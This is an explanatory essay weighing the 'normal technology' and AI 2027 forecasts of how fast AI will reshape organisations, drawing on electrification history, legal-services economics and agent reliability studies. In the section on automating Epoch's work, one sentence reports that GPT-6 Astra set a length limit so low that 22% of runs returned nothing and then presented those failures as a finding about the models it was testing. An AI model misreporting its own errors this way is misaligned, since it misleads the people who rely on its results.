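# AI as Normal Technology versus Rapid Automation: How Fast Will AI Change Organisations?

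## What do the two sides predict, and where do they agree?

Many researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change the economy at least as much as electricity or the internet did, but they disagree about how fast. Those who hold the normal technology view expect the change to take decades, because firms, laws and working habits adapt slowly however good the technology becomes. They also expect people to stay in control of AI. Those who hold the rapid automation view expect AI systems to match the best human workers at nearly everything, quite possibly within ten years, and to transform organisations soon afterwards. Two texts from April 2025 gave the dispute its present form.

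The best-known statement of the rapid automation view is *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a dated story by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. *AI 2027* predicts that superhuman AI will affect the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI for AI research. Each generation of systems helps to build the next, and during 2027 the systems become better than people at every task.

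The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on the governance team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, where he wrote internal reports on how a race to build human-level AI might unfold. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Eli Lifland had a strong record in forecasting competitions, Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the group's material as a readable story. The group wrote the scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

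The title *AI 2027* has caused some confusion. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 was the single most likely year in their forecasts when they published, and that their medians (the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened) were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview podcast, Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one offers specific hypotheses that people can examine, even if any particular one is unlikely. It therefore makes sense to judge the view more by its mechanism, AI speeding up AI research, than by whether events match the dates.

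Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, set out the opposing view in the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 15 April 2025. It came out about two weeks after the scenario by coincidence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarise their argument by saying that a long chain of causes lies between an improvement in what AI can do and any effect on society. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and that every link in the chain takes time and gives people a chance to intervene.

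Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", but they don't mean that it is minor or predictable. They compare it to electricity and note that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers. They also don't expect laboratory progress to stall. They intend their forecast of slow effects to hold even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they think neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the forecast.

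Kokotajlo had made this kind of forecast before, in August 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted models that reason in written steps, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate, but say he mostly got the direction of social effects wrong, as he has conceded. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but it fits the view that capabilities are easier to foresee than their consequences.

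### From a language model to a changed profession

The normal technology argument depends on distinguishing several stages, which an example from law can illustrate. Suppose tests show that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can find the past court decisions that bear on a legal question. That is a capability, something a model can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. A company then builds an application, a legal research product that combines the model with a database of judgments and links that let lawyers check each citation. Adoption happens when a lawyer or firm decides to use the product.

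Diffusion is the wider process by which use grows. Here it would include firms that train their junior staff differently because the old research work is gone, courts that write rules for AI-drafted filings, and clients who refuse to pay by the hour for a search that takes a minute. The number of adopters is a poor measure of diffusion, because it counts a lawyer who tried the product once the same as a lawyer who works in it all day. These lawyers differ in intensity of use, the share of working time or output that involves the technology.

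The legal scholar Paul Ohm uses nearly the same example in a June 2026 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. On his reading of Narayanan and Kapoor, most advances in generative AI so far belong to the stage of invention, with a little product-building, and diffusion remains a distant goal. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, use an example from programming, in which a language model leads to an AI code editor, then to individuals making simple apps with it, and eventually to extremely personalised software. Most people could name the first three steps in 2025, but the last requires people to change what they expect software to be.

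Both sides regard AI as a general-purpose technology, one that is used across most of the economy and leads to further inventions. Both also discuss AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on computers or in the world. A legal agent might read a client's papers, search for precedents, draft a filing and submit it through the court's website. In its scenario for mid-2025, *AI 2027* describes a less capable agent, a personal assistant that can order a burrito, asks before it pays, and struggles to attract many users.

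Two further terms matter most to the dispute. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that makes the next AI better, which in turn improves the one after it. Strong AGI is a demanding version of artificial general intelligence, a term that writers use in very different ways. The two camps agreed to define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, so that it can do virtually everything people can, faster and cheaper. Their shorthand is "humans in the cloud".

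Other definitions of AGI set a much lower bar. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires only that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. By that standard, he judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, to be "almost" AGI. Both camps could accept his judgement without changing their positions, because neither is arguing about AGI in his sense.

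### What AI can do in December 2026

AI's measured abilities have risen very quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, launched in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can find its way through unfamiliar environments. It helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240. It can also operate a computer to fill in forms, update customer records, and install and test software. The launch page also reports much lower scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks.

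METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the leading model could complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert around 12 hours. The figure for the previous leader, released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. The 12-hour estimate was rough, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

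The gains are uneven, which matters for both camps. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works best in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. It works less well for open-ended tasks, whose results someone has to judge. METR's November tests included some of these tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

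The research group Epoch AI ran a similar check on its own office work, from graphic design to planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the models against the standards they apply to employees. The two leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average, but the group would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the employee standard. The tasks came from one small research organisation and were marked by its own staff, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The rapid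 automation side can point to a basic chart-making task that the group had dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Staff now partly automate that step.

### The shared forecasts of November 2025

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop that Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended. For two days they looked for near-term questions on which the two sides held strong, opposing views. They were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised it with him until all of them could sign it. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

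The signatories agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect that until then, people whose tasks are taken over by AI will mostly be able to move to other tasks. Industries will hand over work gradually, as they come to trust the systems and build workflows around them. AI research will speed up, but not dramatically, because automating one part of it will leave another part limiting the overall speed. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* signatories add that they expect AI to stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI arrives, especially if AI takes a long time to go from top-human ability at many jobs to top-human ability at nearly all jobs.

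They also agree that strong AGI, if someone develops and deploys it within the next decade, would not be a normal technology. This is almost true by definition. Workers displaced from one task can usually move to another because people are more adaptable than machines, but strong AGI would be at least as adaptable as people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore concede that their view would fail if this happened.

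The signatories expected AI to match or beat expert humans soon on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single system would do so on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps on all three versions of ARC-AGI. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 came earlier than that, but it does little to favour either side because both had allowed for it. The two sides disagree about what such scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that a high score does not establish the real-world ability the test is supposed to measure. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that there is a gap between scores and real-world ability but think it is smaller, and they treat certain tests of research engineering as important evidence of how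 close AI is to automating its own development.

Despite those high scores, none of the signatories would be much surprised if AI still failed at ordinary errands at the end of 2029, such as reliably booking a flight to Paris on a standard website. They compared this with a travel agent, who may choose an inconvenient flight but will not send a customer to London by accident and then claim to have booked Paris. This is the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do sometimes and what it does dependably enough for people to trust it. A system may do a task well on average but occasionally fail worse than any person would. The *AI 2027* side thinks developers will probably fix this within ten years and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

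The signatories expected early 2029 to look basically like 2025, with AI succeeding at more and more tasks, people still doing most jobs, and strong AGI probably not yet here. They also predicted that AI would not be able to discover new science independently, which the mathematical results of 2026 have already called into question. The *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely", and its median forecasts for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. All the signatories expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and they endorsed several of the same policies, such as independent audits of AI developers.

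### What remains in dispute

The two sides' agreement holds only if strong AGI does not arrive, so their dispute is about whether and when it will. *AI 2027* gives strong AGI a better than even chance of arriving within the decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

The two sides disagree about how strong AGI would arrive, as well as when. Kokotajlo and his co-authors see today's systems as forerunners of strong AGI and expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing in Asterisk, treat strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its surroundings. They doubt that a company can produce it in the laboratory by making language models bigger. Developers would have to put systems to use, see what goes wrong and improve them, and the speed of that loop would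 depend on real-world conditions. If strong AGI came gradually in this way, they think their framework might still be useful.

The remaining question is what would happen to bottlenecks. If a law firm spends 100 hours on a case, 30 of them on legal research, an AI that does the research instantly cuts the total to 70 hours. The firm then works about 1.4 times as fast, and better research software can't raise that figure. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), which can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*). Both sides accept this kind of reasoning for AI as it is now.

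Strong AGI would raise *p*, since by definition it could also draft, negotiate and prepare witnesses. How far *p* rises depends on what the other 70 hours consist of. Strong AGI could take over hours of skilled work, but it would not shorten the wait for a hearing date or for a frightened client to make a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that many of the limits on AI are external in this way, and that a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. That is why they gave little space to recursive self-improvement, although they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it. *AI 2027* predicts that recursive self-improvement will bring an explosion of capability, after which little would probably hold such systems back.

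The two camps also differ in what they are willing to forecast. When the *AI 2027* team asks what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to answer because they think human choices will decide it. This is consistent with the rest of their view, but it makes that view harder to test than a dated scenario. The two sides' predictions for the next few years are also mostly the same, so the disagreement will not be settled soon.

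### Views outside the two camps

By late 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had begun to describe the debate differently. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a new research organisation called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, includes a chart with two axes. The vertical axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. A single scale from sceptic to enthusiast would combine these two judgements.

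The three authors place technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, at the top left, high on potential and low on bottlenecks. They find many heads of AI companies there, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who share the belief and therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. People at the bottom right treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. The authors put themselves at the top right. In their medical example, a determinist predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a defender of existing institutions replies that clinical trials take years. People at the top right accept this but ask whether regulators could make drug testing faster.

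The chart is useful, though its designers placed themselves in the most attractive corner. *AI 2027* accepts a good deal of gradual adoption before strong AGI, so its authors might well object to being placed at the top left. The accompanying research agenda shows more of a shift. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they barely discussed recursive self-improvement, but measuring progress towards it is now the first item on the new organisation's list. They say they take the possibility seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it, and they want early warning if they are wrong.

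The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the terms of the argument. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell (2025) describes the two camps as disagreeing about speed and about whether AI will become a superintelligence with its own agenda. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) instead compare language models with markets and bureaucracies, which also compress more information than any person could handle into something usable. Prices do this for the economy, official statistics for a population, and language models for an enormous body of human writing. On this account, the rupture that some people expect from AI began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and AI is its latest stage.

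Farrell's explanation of why technologies spread slowly is close to the normal technology view, but he puts more weight on conflict. He argues that adoption takes time because it requires social and economic changes, and people fight over those changes and who will benefit from them. In the legal example, he and Shalizi would be less interested in when most firms will use the research product than in what happens when lawyers work from a statistical summary of past judgments rather than the judgments themselves, and who gains power as a result. They offer no timetable, and they think the consequences can't be predicted, only studied as they unfold.

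## Why might organisations take decades to change around AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change rests on four premises. First, AI affects the world only when people use it, whatever it can do in a test. Second, AI takes effect through four stages, each with its own speed limit: researchers build models, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Third, learning and adaptation happen at human speed. Fourth, better models do not remove limits that lie outside the models. If all of this is right, AI could improve enormously in a single year while the economy hardly changed.

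### The four stages

Narayanan's slides match each stage with a way of measuring it and with whatever tends to slow it down.

| Stage | What happens | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and models | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products on the models | Uplift studies, which test whether a product helps professionals do realistic work | The last stretch of product development, and the capability-reliability gap |
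| Adoption | People and teams start to use the products | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and customs change | Economic indicators | The pace of organisational, legal and social change |

In their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that herding among researchers limits invention. Their example was AI researchers' neglect of neural networks, the technique behind today's models, for decades. They also cited Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But their forecast doesn't depend on this limit, and herding has done little to slow the development of the models of 2026.

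Product development looked like a firmer limit in 2025. "AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of social media recommendation systems, which run on general machine-learning models but can need around a million lines of other code to work as a product. AI now writes a good deal of code, so this stage has probably sped up since. The argument that change will take decades therefore depends mostly on learning and adaptation.

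A company can release a product to everyone overnight, but each user still has to change old habits and find out where the product fails. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that users' habits change predictably, whereas nobody can say when an institution will reform. Institutional reform may be quick in one industry and stall for a generation in another.

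### What slows an organisation down

Much of what an organisation knows is tacit: its people know it but have never written it down. New employees pick it up by watching colleagues and making mistakes. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes a five-month study at Google in which researchers gave more than 20 working teams an AI agent as a teammate. The agent could see whatever a human colleague could see and act on its own initiative. It proved useful, but it made mistakes that most employees would have known to avoid without being told. When asked in passing about the progress of a poster, it gave out a link to the draft, although the poster's owner wasn't ready to show it to anyone. It also took minor problems to senior people.

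Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI will have to learn tacit knowledge sector by sector, and for complex work perhaps one organisation at a time, because firms guard their data and regulators restrict what they can share. A good reply is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's proposal, cited in Steve Newman's essay *Lab vs. Life*, that a company could copy an AI worker a million times with its tacit knowledge intact. A firm has to train every new employee, but it might have to train only one agent. In that case tacit knowledge would delay the first useful agent in each firm but do little to slow later ones.

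The gains from AI are also limited when it doesn't speed up the slow step in a workflow, as in small law firms. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) cites a 2017 Clio survey in which lawyers spent only 2.3 hours of an average eight-hour day on billable work. Much of the rest went on finding clients, administration and collecting payment. By the formula in the previous section, an AI that did all the billable work instantly would let such a lawyer handle at most 1.4 times as many cases. Curl and his co-authors note that AI could help these lawyers more by taking over the administration.

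Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI often doesn't speed up the slowest step in a process, because earlier software has already captured many of the easy gains. The steps that are still slow are those that earlier software couldn't speed up, often because of a regulation or some other outside constraint. This is plausible for approvals and hearings, but less convincing for work that was slow only because earlier software couldn't read messy documents, which language models do well.

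Reports from companies that have adopted AI heavily suggest that individuals speed up more than their organisations do. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck 2026), the workplace consultant Brian Elliott says that individuals report gains while their companies see hardly any. He gives the example of software, where AI has sped up writing code but not working out what to do with it. Executives tell Mollick that teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, and that their output has set off infighting with the legal, marketing, engineering and sales departments. These are executives' impressions and the multiples are loose, but the pattern is what one would expect if a few people sped up and everyone whose agreement they needed did not.

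Some changes require many parties to move together. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century although the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious. An airline gains little from installing new equipment until controllers can use it, and controllers gain little until most aircraft carry it. The system also has to keep running during the switch. Better computers have been on sale for decades, so a lack of capability can't explain the delay. But air traffic control has no competitors and its failures kill people, so it is an extreme case and weak evidence about typical firms.

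An AI agent might use a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. Until banks, shops and courts settle who pays in such cases, banks and shops have a reason to hold back. Rob Hornby, who helps to run the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity".

In contests such as lawsuits, AI can make both sides faster without giving either an advantage. Curl and colleagues distinguish a lawyer's outputs, such as motions and briefs, from the outcome a client wants, such as a favourable settlement. The outcome often depends on whose work is better. If AI lets both sides write ten times as many motions, each motion costs less but the client may pay as much as before for the same chance of winning.

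They test this on discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Digital search could have made discovery cheap, but there were also far more documents to search, and lawyers could use that against each other by demanding too much or by burying the useful pages in irrelevant ones. In a survey of Fortune 200 companies, average spending on large lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced more than a thousand pages for every page shown at trial. Curl and his co-authors admit that the evidence is too thin to prove that digitisation caused the rise in spending, but digitisation at least did not reduce it.

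Judges set a further limit. If AI floods the courts with filings, judges must either take longer or delegate more to assistants.

Some legal work, such as estate planning, is not a contest of this kind, and many lawsuits are too one-sided to become an arms race. In American debt-collection cases, more than 70% of defendants lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. A cheap AI adviser could change the result, but even a better model would face the rule against practising law without a licence. When Upsolve, a nonprofit, trained volunteers to help people fill in New York's response form, it had to ask a federal court to protect it from that rule. It won at first, but an appeals court reversed the decision.

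### Electric motors in old factories

These cases show why organisations might change slowly. To judge how slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor turn to history, above all to electricity. The economist Paul David developed the comparison between computers and electricity around 1990 to explain a puzzle. Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate in economics, had remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that the same had been true of the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current.

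Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors still made up well under 0.5% of mechanical power capacity in American manufacturing, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). The share was roughly 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and did not pass half until the 1920s.

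Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains why factory owners were in no hurry to switch from steam to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor. Belts connected the machines to the shafts, so the machines had to stand in rows alongside them. The shafts and belts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

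The first factory owners to electrify replaced the engine with a motor but kept the old shafts and belts that drove the machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The savings were small because fuel was usually only 0.5% to 3% of the total cost of production. Owners did somewhat better with "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines, but this typically cut coal use by only 20 to 25%, or less than 1% of total cost.

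The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement engineers called unit drive. They could then place the machines in the order of the work. With no shafts overhead, they could run cranes anywhere in the building and put up lighter roofs. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without adding floor space. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories often produced 20 or 30% more, or even more than that, with the same space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

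Owners also had to change how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor note that workers in the redesigned factories had more autonomy, which called for different hiring and training, and that firms had to experiment to find out what worked.

Productivity rose once the new arrangement had spread. David and Wright (1999), in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*, describe a pause of about three decades when American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the capital and labour used. After 1919 the rate was above 5%. David found that the surge was strongly associated with unit drive. The association leaves room for other causes, but the timing fits. Devine's figures show that output per hour of work rose 72% between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital also rose, after falling for forty years.

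### Why productivity may fall before it rises

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson use the term "productivity J-curve" for the path that a reorganising economy may follow. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology first have to spend time and money on training, new procedures and failed experiments. This spending makes them better organised, but official statistics mostly don't count that improvement as output. Measured productivity therefore dips and later climbs, like the letter J.

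A firm with 100 workers who each produce one unit a day might move ten of them to redesigning how it works. Statisticians would then record 90 units from 100 workers, a 10% fall in productivity, because they don't count the redesign work as output. Nobody has become less productive. If the redesign succeeds and all 100 workers later produce 130 units, the statisticians would record a 44% rise from the bottom of the dip. That overstates the improvement, because the firm produced 100 units before the redesign began.

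David made a related argument about computers. Firms invested heavily in ventures they later abandoned, and some of the benefits never appeared in the statistics. A 24-hour telephone line for airline bookings, for example, makes life easier for customers but doesn't show up in the industry's measured output.

The J-curve makes it hard to interpret the figures for AI. According to Peck, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker and profit margins had stayed flat at large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Slok concluded that AI had brought those companies no financial payoff, but the figures would look the same if they were at the bottom of the J. One way to tell the difference is to check whether they are still paying to reorganise, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hornby reports a rush of business from companies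 that want help, though as a consultant he has a stake in saying so, while Slok sees companies outside technology pulling back. Companies that stop halfway will have spent money on reorganising without getting the later gains.

### What does the thesis rule out?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and they call it a very weak claim. Parts of it are close to true by definition. A model that nobody uses can hardly affect the economy, and people unsurprisingly take time to learn things. If this were the whole thesis, it couldn't support a forecast.

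The premise about use rules out less than it seems to. An AI company that puts its own model to work on research is using that model, even if no customer ever sees it. The central mechanism of *AI 2027* is consistent with the premise, because the fictional company OpenBrain can build its next system without waiting for slow-moving law firms or hospitals to adopt AI.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that improvements in capability won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. On their view, if a much better model appears while an industry's rules and workflows stay the same, the industry's results should change little. If firms in many industries began to reorganise sooner each time a better model came out, this claim would be in doubt. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also rule out the automation of a large part of the economy at one particular moment, and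 expect different sectors to feel the effects on different timescales.

The normal technology thesis is partly a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many of the limits on AI's power *should* lie outside the systems. If companies removed human checks because agents had become cheap and good enough, the forecast would fail, but the recommendation would still stand as advice that people had ignored. *Lab vs. Life* reduces the position to a prediction that there is no fast path to an AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice by people to resist the temptation to take humans out of the loop. Only the prediction is about AI, because the choice depends on how firms and governments respond to competition, and history offers examples of both restraint and recklessness.

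### Where does "decades" come from?

If the stages follow one another, the time between a new method and its full effect is the sum of four delays. AI could shrink the delays for invention and product development to almost nothing. The four premises imply that the delays for learning and adaptation would remain, but not whether they would last three years or thirty. Narayanan and Kapoor get "decades" from the history of electricity, computers and the internet, and they expect AI to follow the same course.

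Electrification is an imperfect guide to how long AI will take to change organisations, because AI mostly arrives on computers that firms already own. Factory owners who wanted unit drive, with a motor for each machine, had to buy motors with five to seven times the total capacity that group drive required, where one motor ran several machines. They often needed a different building to get the full benefit. Old plants stayed in use because they still worked. A former employee of a shoe factory in Maine told Devine that the factory ran on line shafts until 1962. Crocker was reporting large gains by 1901, so some of the delay that followed must have come from the cost of equipment and buildings rather than from ignorance of how to use them.

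Narayanan and Kapoor concede that diffusion has probably become slightly faster because AI products now reach everyone at once. People once had to save up for a computer and then put up with a slow internet connection, which gave them years to get used to the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor are guessing at the size of the speed-up, since they offer no estimate of it.

The personal computer is a closer match for AI, and it better supports the case for slow change. By the late 1980s cheap computers had spread across office desks, yet David found that they had done very little to change how groups of people worked together. Firms tended to start with whatever was easiest for the organisation. In his example, a computer made a business letter look better, but producing it now also involved company templates, file servers, backups and technical support. Many firms never checked whether the letter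 cost less. A company could likewise fail to reorganise if, as Mollick puts it, 10,000 people have 10,000 private AI accounts.

Computers may have raised productivity sooner than the dynamo did, however. In January 2000, David noted that American labour productivity had grown faster since 1997, ten years after Solow's remark, though he knew the improvement might be temporary. If computers were the cause, the wait after desktop machines spread was closer to fifteen years than to the dynamo's forty.

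David wrote that transitions to a new technology typically take decades, but he did not treat the delay as a law. He thought their speed depends on how hard it is to alter everything connected with the technology. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he stressed that the process is contingent and path-dependent, so early choices and accidents affect where it leads. A handful of past cases gives a reasonable starting estimate for AI, but it can't show that AI will be as hard to fit into organisations as electric motors were.

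Competition could speed up the change. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies willing to ignore rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, could adopt AI quickly and drive slower rivals out. Such firms would have no old workflows to redesign. Electricity had newcomers too. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory with six wings of workshops, a layout that would have been very awkward with steam-driven shafts, but factories like this did not make the wider change quick. New entrants might matter more this time, at least where no licence is required, because starting a software company takes far less capital than building a factory. Established firms are also under pressure. A recruiter told Peck that some companies were replacing 20 to 30% of their senior leaders because those leaders couldn't make the change to AI.

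The premises therefore give reason to expect a delay that better models alone won't remove. The conclusion that it will last decades also assumes that reorganising around AI will be about as hard as reorganising around electricity or computers, and that people will have to do most of the reorganising themselves.

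## Do safety requirements slow AI in high-stakes work?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, criminal justice and driving. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that safety already puts very strong limits on the speed of adoption in such work, and predicted that it would continue to. These limits don't depend on habit or inertia, because a hospital might be eager for a new tool, have the money and staff for it, and still be right to wait.

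Testing, regulation, liability and professional codes can all slow the use of AI in high-stakes work. Developers have to test a system for conditions they can't fully foresee, which gets harder as the system becomes more complex. Regulators can keep a product off the market. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor think the complaint that such rules are already too onerous is credible. Courts and tribunals decide who pays for errors. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. Professional codes also put individuals at risk, since a lawyer is responsible for every citation in a filing even if a chatbot wrote it.

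Regulators can stop a product before it hurts anyone. Liability and professional discipline usually apply only after something has gone wrong, so they slow adoption only to the extent that people worry about them beforehand.

### The capability-reliability gap

The gap between what an AI system can do sometimes and what it does reliably grows with the length of the task. Suppose an AI agent needs 20 steps to process an insurance claim, gets each step right 99% of the time, and spoils the claim if it makes a single mistake. It would process 82% of claims correctly (0.99^20). At 95% per step, it would process only 36% correctly. To get 99% of claims right, it would need about 99.95% accuracy per step, which is one mistake in 2,000 steps instead of one in 100.

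The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never notices them. An agent that caught and repaired nine out of ten of its own mistakes would have an effective error rate of 0.1% per step and process 98% of claims correctly. People also make mistakes at every stage of office work, and organisations cope because somebody usually catches them. Organisations considering an agent therefore need to know how often it makes mistakes that neither it nor anyone else catches in time.

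In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose.

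Researchers who tested AI agents borrowed their standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers look at more than the average success rate. They scored whether an agent got the same result each time, whether it coped with changed conditions, and whether it could tell when it was likely to be wrong. They reported the severity of failures separately because an average can hide a rare disaster.

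Over two years, AI agents' accuracy improved rapidly, but their reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on customer service tasks and barely at all on the GAIA benchmark. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Most coped well when a tool broke, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models estimated their own accuracy better and broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

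Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five of its attempts scores 1, as does one that fails all five, but one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it most of the time therefore scores as less consistent, although it has become more useful. This might explain some of the flat trend on the harder benchmark. It can't explain the trouble with rephrased requests, which the group measured differently.

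The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each. Its newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Any agent whose accuracy gets close enough to 100% will necessarily be consistent too. So the two camps' disagreement over whether developers will close the gap in five or ten years, or much later, is partly about how hard the last few percentage points of accuracy will be.

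Rabanser and colleagues make one argument that does not depend on their scores. An agent that gets 90% of tasks right and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant, because a person reviews its work, but it would be unacceptable in a job where its output takes effect immediately. They say AI coding assistants are widely used despite making mistakes because people review the output.

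### Old statistics in courts and welfare offices

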